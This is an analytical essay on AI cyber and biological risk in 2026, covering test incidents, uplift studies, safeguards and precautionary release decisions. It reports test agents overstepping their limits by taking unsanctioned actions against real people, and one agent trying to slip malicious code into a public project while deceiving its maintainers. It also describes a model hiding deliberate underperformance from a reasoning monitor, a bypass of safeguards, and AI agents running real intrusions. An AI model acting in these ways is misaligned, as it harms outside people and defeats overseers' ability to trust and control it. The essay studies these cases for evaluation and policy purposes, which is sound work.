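On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents working on a simulated network had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers, one of whom rejected the code. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert and has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

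AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of their test environment. It had accepted that risk with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Nobody was watching the runs live with purpose-built tools, and nobody had told the agents not to use the internet in this way. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. That mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed.

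AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Nine came from the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms, and one from the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5's rate of 21 percent is a poor estimate of how often it would take such actions elsewhere, partly because the runs weren't independent, as some agents found and used what an earlier one had left online.

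The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs, or about nine each. Nine clean runs leave an upper bound of about 28 percent on a model's rate of unsanctioned actions, so these runs don't show that those models are safe to test with open internet access.

Other testers had similar failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases because it left out some tests that also had internet access. In August, OpenAI disclosed incidents at two outside testers that also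 involved reduced safeguards.

Cutting off the internet completely would prevent most of this, but it would also make the tests less realistic. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that controlled access is sometimes critical, because real attackers rely on the internet and a test without it may miss the threat it is meant to measure. Irregular sells such tests, so it has an interest in keeping them possible, but the argument is sound. However, it justifies access only to particular sites and tools, not the open access that AISI's agents had.

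Simulating the people and websites as well is safer, but it makes the results harder to interpret. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Testers therefore can't dismiss bad behavior in a simulation just because the model wrote that nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results with other developers' models.

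AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, reports three changes made with support from the NCSC. AISI tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. It could then resume most of its testing, though it describes these changes as only a first phase. In its later account of the incident, AISI (2026) says test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

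The pause left a gap of about two months in the government's hardest cyber tests while models were improving quickly. In November, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy without internet access, which protected outsiders but may have hidden some of what the model can do.

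## The case for calling current risk relatively low

Test scores can be too high or too low, but officials still have to tell the public how much danger it faces now. A common answer has been that the risk is relatively low. Whether that is right depends on the date, whether the risk is cyber or biological, and what it is being compared with.

### Low compared with what?

One way to judge the current risk is to compare it with other threats. If a natural pandemic that kills 15 million people, as COVID-19 did in its first two years, comes once a century, it kills an average of 150,000 people a year. AI-assisted attacks that killed an average of 10,000 people a year would be a low risk by comparison. This helps a government decide which threats to worry about most, but not how much to spend on each, because the smaller risk may be far cheaper to reduce.

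Current risk can also be called low compared with the risk from future models. That will stay true for as long as models keep making attacks easier, so an official could truthfully say it every year while the risk rose tenfold.

A government could judge risk against a fixed standard, such as tolerating at most a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people. It would have to choose both the probability and the size of the harm, and the choice of harm matters a lot. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters answered separate questions about a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population, a smaller AI disaster, and losses from cybercrime. Someone could sensibly call the chance of the 10 percent catastrophe low and still expect cybercrime losses to rise sharply.

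### The argument

The usual case for "relatively low" goes like this:

1. AI models add little to what attackers can already do.
2. Other obstacles, such as scarce materials, missing skills and alert defenders, stop most people who try.
3. Safeguards keep most of the rest from getting a model's help.
4. No AI-enabled catastrophe has happened.
5. The current risk is therefore relatively low.

The argument that current risk is relatively low is stronger than it may look, because it can hold even if one of its claims is wrong. If models turn out to help a lot, an attacker may still have no laboratory, and a model may still refuse to help an attacker who has one. The argument's weakness is that these obstacles would stop most attackers, not all. Stopping 99 attackers in 100 would be excellent protection against ordinary crime, but here a single successful attack could be a catastrophe.

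### How much models add in biology

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) made the best early case that models add little risk. It reviewed the published research and concluded that neither the language models of the time nor specialized biological tools posed an immediate risk. The first and last authors worked at Cohere, which sells language models, but the others included researchers from Stanford, MIT and the Ada Lovelace Institute.

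The review covered four studies in which people used language models to plan a biological attack. In one, from 2023, three small groups of students without scientific training got help from chatbots, and the researchers concluded that models would make pandemic pathogens widely accessible. Nobody in that study worked without a model, so it couldn't measure uplift. The other three, by RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic, compared models with the internet and found no clear benefit. Peppin and colleagues describe all three results as non-significant, which slightly overstates the evidence against uplift, since Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" without giving full statistics. Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, took part in all three studies, so they were less independent than they appear. A US national security commission on biotechnology likewise argued in January 2024 that models offered no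 information beyond what was already on the internet.

This judgment holds up fairly well for the models of 2023 but not for later ones, at least on written tasks. Novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues were more than three times as accurate with models from early 2025, and AISI found a clear benefit for non-experts writing virology protocols. Both studies used the internet-only comparison that Peppin and colleagues wanted.

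Their other argument has held up better. They complained that nobody had tested whether better information leads to success at the later stages of an attack, and they wanted researchers to study the whole chain. The Active Site trial has since tested part of that chain in a laboratory and found no significant benefit on its main outcome. This result counts in their favor, though the trial used models from mid-2025 that sometimes gave novices bad advice.

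Peppin and colleagues also thought that specialized biological tools were too brittle to be very dangerous. For instance, structures predicted by AlphaFold had worked less well in some drug design than structures measured by experiment. According to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), a Stanford team reported in August 2026 that it had used generative AI to design a synthetic virus. The team members were specialists with a laboratory, so the result is evidence about what AI adds for experts, not beginners.

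Anthropic has become less confident that its models pose little risk. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), it says that its 2025 models were "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that the evidence for today's models is "no longer certain". Anthropic is admitting that it can't rule out the danger, which is different from finding that its models have become dangerous.

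Experts outside the companies are worried too, but the best-known recent figure is hard to interpret. Bettelheim and Owens cite a poll of more than 100 national security specialists that the Institute for Security and Technology published in September 2026. In it, 70 percent said that AI already makes it meaningfully more likely that somebody will develop a bioweapon, or will make it so within two to three years. The published figure combines both answers, so the specialists who think the risk has already risen could be nearly all of that 70 percent or very few of them.

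### How much models add in cyber

The claim has held up less well in cyber. In early 2024, the NCSC assessed how much AI would help three groups of attackers at each stage of an intrusion. For lateral movement (getting from one computer to others inside a network), it expected minimal uplift for the two more skilled groups and none for the least skilled. This was a reasonable judgment about models that couldn't carry out many steps in sequence. In the Zero Energy test in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra started from a foothold in a simulated company network and took over the network in all twelve attempts. Such a takeover depends heavily on lateral movement.

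The best remaining support comes from the same agency, the NCSC. Martin reports that in November 2026 it said AI-assisted attacks were exploiting only familiar weaknesses, and that the attackers' tools gave them no capability beyond what a typical attacker could already get. An organization that had done the basics well was still fairly safe from these attacks.

Anthropic seems to disagree. One of its headings is "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", and it says that AI has closed the gap in labor and tools that used to separate state-sponsored teams from individuals. The two accounts are compatible, because models can add little to attackers' techniques and still greatly increase the damage. An attacker who can do nothing new is a much bigger threat if they can do it to fifty companies a week instead of one.

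### The other obstacles

Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access to materials needed for a biological attack. Suppose that one person in a million would want to commit mass murder this way, and that the rate is the same among scientists. The expected number of people with both the ability and the desire would be 0.03. If AI expanded the capable group to 3 million, it would be 3. The real figures are unknown, but the example shows why a small capable group makes an attack less likely and why experts worry about anything that enlarges the group.

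Terrorists' past choices of technology also support the skeptics' view. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt, and many feared AI threats are still hypothetical. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effects on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses.

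Terrorists' preference for cheap and reliable tools is less reassuring now that chatbots are cheap and increasingly reliable. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that Boko Haram has integrated AI into its combat and daily operations. This is good evidence that a violent group with limited means will adopt AI, but poor evidence about biological attacks, because a group can use a chatbot every day without wanting a pathogen or being able to make one.

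Some of the physical obstacles are also weaker than they seem. British guidance recommends that companies screen customers and orders for synthetic genetic material, but compliance is voluntary (EconoTimes, *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks*, 2026).

The main obstacle to cyber-attacks is the target's defences. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and called it "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. But The Record reported that AISI found it hard to judge how the model would do against well-defended targets, and AISI's later tests haven't settled that.

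Real intrusions give some evidence of how well defenses work, and it isn't reassuring. Anthropic describes criminals, apparently affiliates of a data-theft group called ShinyHunters, who went from one stolen developer credential to full administrative control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another operation, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, AI agents checked whether security products had detected the attackers' software and rebuilt it until the products no longer did. The victims had at least ordinary protection. But Anthropic picked its most notable cases, so we can't tell from them how often defenders stop such attacks.

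Defenders also have AI, but Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that they can't yet use it as freely as attackers can, and he expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defenses struggle to keep up (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). That seems right for now, because a company has to worry about its own agent crashing its payroll system, while an attacker doesn't care if that happens to a victim.

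### Safeguards, and how long they last

David Stiefel argues in *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026) that the risks in Anthropic's September report are manageable because companies, researchers and governments are investing in safeguards and detection. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published the post. Two of the report's five biological cases support his argument. In one, Anthropic's filter blocked every request that the company linked to a worrying grant application. In the other, the filter limited a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that their help was mostly clerical.

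The rest of the report is less reassuring. Anthropic banned the operator of a service that covertly accessed its models, but the operator was back within days. In two other biological cases, the filter did little to impede the work. Anthropic says this was by design, because it built the filter to keep novices away from known weapons, and these users were scientists whose research could produce medicines as well as harmful agents. It concluded that a filter can't reliably identify a user's intent in such work, and that it can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users.

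This weakens the whole argument, not just the claim about safeguards. Suppose obstacles stop 99 percent of attackers and safeguards stop 90 percent. If the two work independently, one attacker in a thousand gets past both. But the people who get past the obstacles are mostly trained scientists with laboratories, whom safeguards are worst at stopping. If safeguards stop only beginners, who would have failed anyway, one attacker in a hundred still gets through, the same as with no safeguards.

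Cyber safeguards have had one clear success. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which have the strongest protections. Every case it found involved its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. But those weaker models were good enough for campaigns against many victims.

Safeguards on closed models also limit risk only temporarily, because open-weight models catch up. AISI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so open-weight models should have reached a similar level between August and November. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so an open-weight equivalent should arrive between mid-March and mid-June 2027. These dates assume that the lag stays constant, and the lag on test tasks may differ from the lag in real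 attacks.

The timing fits the NCSC's report of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The NCSC attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software, combined with cheap open models or resold access. The match in timing may be a coincidence, since the hacking software also improved in 2026.

A head start of four to seven months is still useful in software, where a company can fix a flaw in that time and its customers can install the fix. It is much less useful in biology, where a head start would have to be long enough for work such as building up vaccine stocks. There may be hardly any head start in biology, since the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a different version of the same virology test. Safeguards on open models don't offer much protection either. Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation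 of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026) describes a benchmark in which open models stripped of their safety controls complied with almost every request.

### Cyber-attacks that have happened

In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which a suspected Chinese state group used Claude against about 30 organizations. The company estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made a few key decisions. The attackers got into only a small number of their targets, and Claude's output sometimes included false reports of success.

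A model can do a large share of the work in an attack without providing much uplift. A state group with trained staff might have broken into the same organizations without AI, only more slowly. The account also comes from the company whose product the attackers used. It is good evidence that models could run long stretches of a real operation by late 2025, but much weaker evidence that using AI made the operation more harmful.

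By September 2026, Anthropic said this way of working had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One criminal affiliate broke into a software supplier and took data from about 200 of its customers. It also collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The report gives no estimate of total losses, so it is unclear whether any of these campaigns caused more than $1 billion in losses. But breaking into a supplier to reach its customers is one way a small team could cause large-scale damage.

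The Prime Minister has also said that an attack on the UK's benefits department was likely AI-enabled. It is therefore not certain that the attackers used AI, and even if they did, the attack might have happened without it. The statement matters mainly because heads of government rarely say how an attack was carried out without advice from their security agencies.

Observations in this field go out of date quickly. On September 22, 2026, Martin wrote that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks that dated from September. Anyone who cited the lack of a rise that month as evidence of low risk was relying on an observation that would soon no longer hold.

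### What the biological cases show

The five biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report are the most detailed public evidence of worrying use in biology. Two involved research that could make viruses more dangerous, one involved a grant application about how certain viruses resist the immune system, and two involved toxins. The work in all five could have had medical uses. Anthropic doesn't assert that the scientists intended harm, and it says the cases are not evidence that biological threats made worse by Claude are imminent.

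Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, took a graver view. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. The published details establish that scientists in state-supported programs wanted the models enough to conceal where they were, but not that they were developing weapons. Anthropic adds that most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program thought their work was basic or defensive science, so Weber could still be right even if a scientist's intentions were innocent.

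Unlike the beginners in most uplift trials, these users already had training, institutions and in some cases probably access to live viruses. Saving such a team a few weeks might matter more than raising a student from incompetent to mediocre, but a trial on students would not detect that benefit.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity connected with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This figure is more useful than the five selected cases because it gives a denominator, though it covers only one company's products and only the users Anthropic managed to identify.

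In October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that AI could change the biological weapons threat, but said the outcome he feared had not yet occurred. EconoTimes reports that MI5 also set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre in 2026, which draws on AISI and other agencies. MI5 can see intelligence that outsiders can't, so his statement is better evidence than an absence of news stories. But he was describing the past and gave no probability for next year, and intelligence agencies might not detect a lone attacker working quietly.

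### Why quiet years prove little

Imagine that there are ten serious attempts at a biological attack each year, and that each has a 0.1 percent chance of killing a million people. With *n* attempts, each with a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%

The expected number of deaths per year is 10 × 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 10,000. Now suppose that AI doubles the chance that each attempt succeeds:

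| | 0.1% per attempt | 0.2% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack that kills a million, per year | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Expected deaths per year | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Chance of at least one such attack in ten years | 9.5% | 18.1% |
| Chance of three years without one | 97.0% | 94.2% |

Most people would call a 2 percent chance low, even though in this example AI is responsible for 10,000 expected deaths a year. The risk is also 200 times the one-in-10,000 standard suggested earlier. Saying "the risk is low" can therefore be correct about the probability and still badly mislead a listener who takes it as a statement about expected harm.

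The last row of the table shows why the lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence. Three years without one are almost as likely if AI has doubled the risk as if it has had no effect. Someone who initially considered the two equally likely would still put the chance of a doubling at about 49 percent after those three years. Ruling out a yearly risk of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, with no change in the technology.

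A period without disasters is stronger evidence against frequent harms than against rare ones. If AI were causing a billion-dollar cyber-attack once a month on average, there would be only about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in three months. Officials can therefore learn something useful about common cyber-attacks from the absence of disasters, but almost nothing about rare pandemics.

Ten attempts a year is probably far too high an estimate for biology, given that writers still rely on Aum Shinrikyo as their main example three decades later. With one attempt per decade, the expected toll without AI falls by a factor of 100, to 100 deaths a year. Tests of a model cannot measure how often people attempt attacks.

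The calculation also changes only the chance of success. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) considers how AI and an increase in smaller wars might also affect the number and severity of attempts at catastrophic terrorism. It concludes that more such wars would probably increase the expected harm, particularly in biology. The evidence is strongest for the success rate and weaker for attempts and severity, but the three factors multiply. If each rose by 25 percent, which might be hard to notice in any one of them, expected harm would nearly double.

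Officials could learn more by studying failed attempts than by waiting for successful ones. Data on how many people try, how far they get and what stops them would help replace the invented figures in the table, and AI companies hold much of that data.

### Cyber and biology now get different verdicts

In early 2024, the American commission saw no significant increase in biological risk, and the NCSC similarly expected AI to give only minimal help with some of the hardest stages of an intrusion.

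The assessed cyber risk then rose step by step. In May 2025 the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of intrusions more effective and lead to more frequent and intense threats up to 2027. In its 2026 annual review, the agency said that AI had already begun to reshape the threat but was unlikely to change what hostile groups want (NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). A forecast followed in November that AI-powered attacks would hit Britain's critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving organizations exposed).

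On December 1, after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which said that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations", not only those that spies or skilled criminals would normally target. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and wants companies to expose less of their networks to the internet and install fixes within hours. That advice would be hard to justify if the agency thought the risk to company networks was low. But the agency is judging the risk of break-ins, and most break-ins cause far less harm than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

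Officials have made no comparable announcement about biology, and nobody in government has said publicly that a model has made a biological attack more likely to succeed. McCallum's October statement is a warning about what could happen. EconoTimes also summarizes AISI's findings from December 2025, including the mildly reassuring one that models still struggled to complete a whole DNA design task.

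Some of this difference is real, because cyber-attacks have no physical stage and attackers are already using AI to carry them out. But some of it comes from what each kind of test can show. AISI can watch a model take over a network, and the NCSC can then react to a definite event. No safe biological test could produce an equivalent result, so officials would probably still describe biology as a future concern even if the danger had grown considerably.

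In December 2026, anyone who calls the cyber risk "relatively low" can only mean the risk of catastrophe, and has to explain why the NCSC's forecast for critical infrastructure doesn't worry them. It is still defensible to call the probability of a biological attack this year relatively low. That description is much harder to defend for expected harm, because nobody knows the number of attempts or their chance of success well enough to estimate it.

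### Predictions that could turn out wrong

One way to make this debate more precise is to state in advance what would prove a view wrong. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) tries to do this. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out why. The paper examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

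Stephen Casper, the first author listed, also co-wrote *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. He hasn't necessarily changed his mind, because the 2024 paper assessed the models of its time and left open what later ones might do. His authorship of both suggests that researchers who found the early evidence weak can take the present danger seriously.

Writing the predictions down beforehand protects against hindsight bias, since after an attack it will be easy to say which mistake led to it. But predictions about how the first attack will happen can't be tested until there is one. A decade without an attack wouldn't refute them or show that the people who called the risk low were right.

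Skeptics could make predictions that tests could disprove within a year or two, without anyone getting hurt. For example, they might predict that if Active Site repeated its laboratory trial with a 2026 model, novices using the model would still do no better than an internet-only group. They might also predict that no model will take over a simulated network while a professional team is defending it.

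## Decisions made when danger cannot be ruled out

A new laboratory trial would take a year or more, but a developer usually decides what to do with a finished model within weeks. Companies and officials therefore must act on incomplete evidence. Since 2025, the leading companies have often treated models that might be dangerous as if they were dangerous.

### Shown, not shown and not ruled out

Testers can reach three different findings about a model:

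- Danger shown: the model completed the dangerous task, or gave people a large measured advantage.
- Danger not shown: testers looked for the ability and didn't find it.
- Danger not ruled out: the evidence fits a harmless model, but it also fits a dangerous one.

A test result can show no sign of danger without ruling it out. Twelve failures in twelve runs, for example, are still compatible with a success rate of 22 percent. To rule danger out, testers need to see the model fail a test that a dangerous model would almost certainly pass.

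Under a precautionary rule, a developer that can't rule out danger applies the protections it would use if it had found danger. This reduces the chance of releasing a dangerous model without enough protection, but makes it more likely that the developer will restrict a harmless one. Suppose *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, *H* is the harm that restrictions would prevent if it is, and *C* is the cost of the restrictions if it isn't. Restricting the model is the better choice when:

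*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If the harm (*H*) is 100 times the cost (*C*), a developer should restrict the model whenever the chance of danger is above about 1 percent. If the harm is only ten times the cost, the cutoff rises to about 9 percent. Trials with ten people per group can rarely reduce the remaining chance of danger to 1 percent. Nobody knows the real values of *H* and *C*. Most objections to the rule are claims that *C* is larger than it looks or that *H* is smaller.

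### Claude Opus 4

By 2025, Anthropic's safety policy required stronger protections for a model if it reached a threshold, or if the company hadn't yet determined that it was "sufficiently far below" one. In *Activating ASL3 Protections*, published in May 2025, the company said it didn't know whether Claude Opus 4 needed the stronger standard but was applying it anyway. The uplift measured in the planning trial for that model had been just under Anthropic's limit.

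The new protections included filters that check conversations in real time for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic aimed these filters at long chains of assistance rather than at single facts that anyone can look up. It also adopted more than 100 security controls against theft of the model, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started preparing the protections early because it expected one of its next models to come close to the threshold.

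Anthropic did rule out the need for the next, stricter level. It also said it might remove the new protections if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. This is sensible, because a precaution taken when danger can't be ruled out should end if later tests rule it out. But we can't learn much from the outcome about whether the decision was right. If nobody used Opus 4 for a biological attack, the filters may have worked, or there may have been nothing for them to stop.

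### OpenAI's "High" rating for biology

OpenAI announced in June 2025 that its models were approaching its "High" threshold for biology, which concerns meaningful help to novices. In July, ChatGPT agent, which could operate a web browser and other software, became the first product to receive that rating. OpenAI called the rating precautionary because it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

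More than a year later, its reasoning was much the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results of four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, with thresholds based on experts' scores:

| Test | Threshold | Raw score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
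| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get an upper estimate, because a model that refuses a question might have known the answer. On the tacit knowledge test, this alone moves Astra from well below the threshold to well above it. OpenAI also says that this test and the one on unpublished protocols may be saturated. On the other two tests, Astra passed one and failed one. OpenAI considered other evidence too, including red-teaming and earlier laboratory studies, but these scores don't show that Astra is dangerous, only that danger can't be ruled out.

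OpenAI was less cautious about its higher "Critical" threshold for biology, which concerns helping experts with new threats. It used four tests of biological prediction, three of them new, and Astra didn't reach the threshold set for any of them. OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. The tests did not show danger at that level, which is weaker than ruling it out. The test thresholds are also preliminary, and OpenAI expects to change them. It set those for the new tests partly from a survey of 14 outside experts.

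Low scores are also becoming harder to trust. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a set of questions about hazardous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of Astra's deliberately wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it held back on the real tests. But if it did covertly hold back, OpenAI says, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

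### The "Critical" cyber rating

In cybersecurity, OpenAI went from doubt to a positive finding in less than a month. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, from a few days of results. It paused internal work with Astra unless the work met stricter security requirements, and it began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

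On September 1, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It released the model two days later. OpenAI's policy requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model during development and before release, and the company judged that it had them.

OpenAI published a fair amount of evidence for the rating. Its experts gave Astra a goal and basic research tools, then supervised it without suggesting ideas. The model found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and turned them into a working attack after 29 hours. That version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, but Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account.

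Astra's perfect score on one public benchmark is weaker evidence, because some of the flaws were probably in its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different one that it recalled.

A model can meet the threshold by developing attacks on "many" hardened critical systems, but the published expert tests cover only one browser and one operating system. Irregular tested Astra separately and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI may have had better results because it let the model run up to 64 helper agents at once. A skeptical reader could still have called the rating slightly premature in September. The rating looks better supported now. A model can also meet the threshold by carrying out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, and Thesis9 notes that AISI's results on Zero Energy support the rating on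 that ground.

### Different versions for different users

A developer can reduce the cost of caution by restricting some users more than others. GPT-6 Astra has roughly three levels of cyber access. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a version that refuses most requests with both defensive and offensive uses. Ordinary users get the standard safeguards. Vetted security workers can apply for a program called Daybreak Blue, which makes a large difference:

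| Task | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a test attack to confirm a flaw | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
| Simulated attacks to test defenses | 7.4% completed | 76.9% completed |

Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of a broader set of advanced cyber requests, many of them outside the program's purpose. OpenAI runs a separate biology program open to vetted organizations.

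Anthropic sells its most capable model under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported in June that the company was releasing Fable 5 to the public and planning a more standardized program to give vetted users Mythos 5. Anthropic was already making exceptions in May 2025, when it let some users have unfiltered output.

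Vetting shifts the task from judging requests to judging applicants, which is easier when the applicant is a hospital or a known security firm. But an attacker can steal a vetted user's account, and a trusted employee can misuse one. OpenAI includes both threats in its threat model and requires extra account security for individual members of Daybreak Blue.

### The US government's order and the Anthropic ban

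The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government a covered model up to 30 days before they planned to share it with other trusted partners. The order's section on testing doesn't mention biology, and it states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

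Ten days later, on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had released both models on June 9. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone.

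The government didn't publish its letter or its evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company had received only verbal evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards. Reuters later saw a copy of the letter. In it, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The two explanations are compatible, because Fable would be more useful to a foreign agency that could get past the safeguards.

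Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the most detailed public account. Amazon researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight it tried could produce the demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5 model and China's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, Amazon's report showed that Fable's safeguards had a gap but not that the gap gave attackers anything new. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and outsiders can't check it against Amazon's report.

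The department restored some US organizations' access to Mythos 5 on June 26 and withdrew the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Fable became available again on July 1, after 19 days offline. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick attributed the decision to a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Nobody has explained publicly how blocking one technique changed those risks enough to justify lifting a worldwide restriction.

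OpenAI got similar treatment without a formal order. Under pressure from the administration, it first released its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organizations, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI said this shouldn't become "the long-term default".

Officials finished the voluntary testing framework by its deadline at the start of August, as Stanciuc reported, but the public still can't see the benchmarks, the threshold for a covered model, or any results.

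### Costs to defenders and medical research

Even when a model really is dangerous, most of the people its safeguards stop are harmless. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would create more friction than the company ultimately wants, and might interrupt long tasks that have nothing to do with security. Anthropic's new filter also flags ordinary coding and debugging more often. Such delays can increase risk, because a defender who can't confirm a flaw may not fix it in time.

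Vetted access works well for large security teams. It is less useful to a volunteer who maintains popular software, or to a small hospital whose only technician has never heard of Daybreak. OpenAI lets individuals apply, and the June order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get suitable tools. How well this works will depend on how quickly these individuals and organizations can get approval.

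Safeguards have hindered legitimate users more in biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. In August, it changed the filter and cut these diversions by about 85 percent, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable 5 could then give patients more help with laboratory results and doctors more help with clinical work, but it still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

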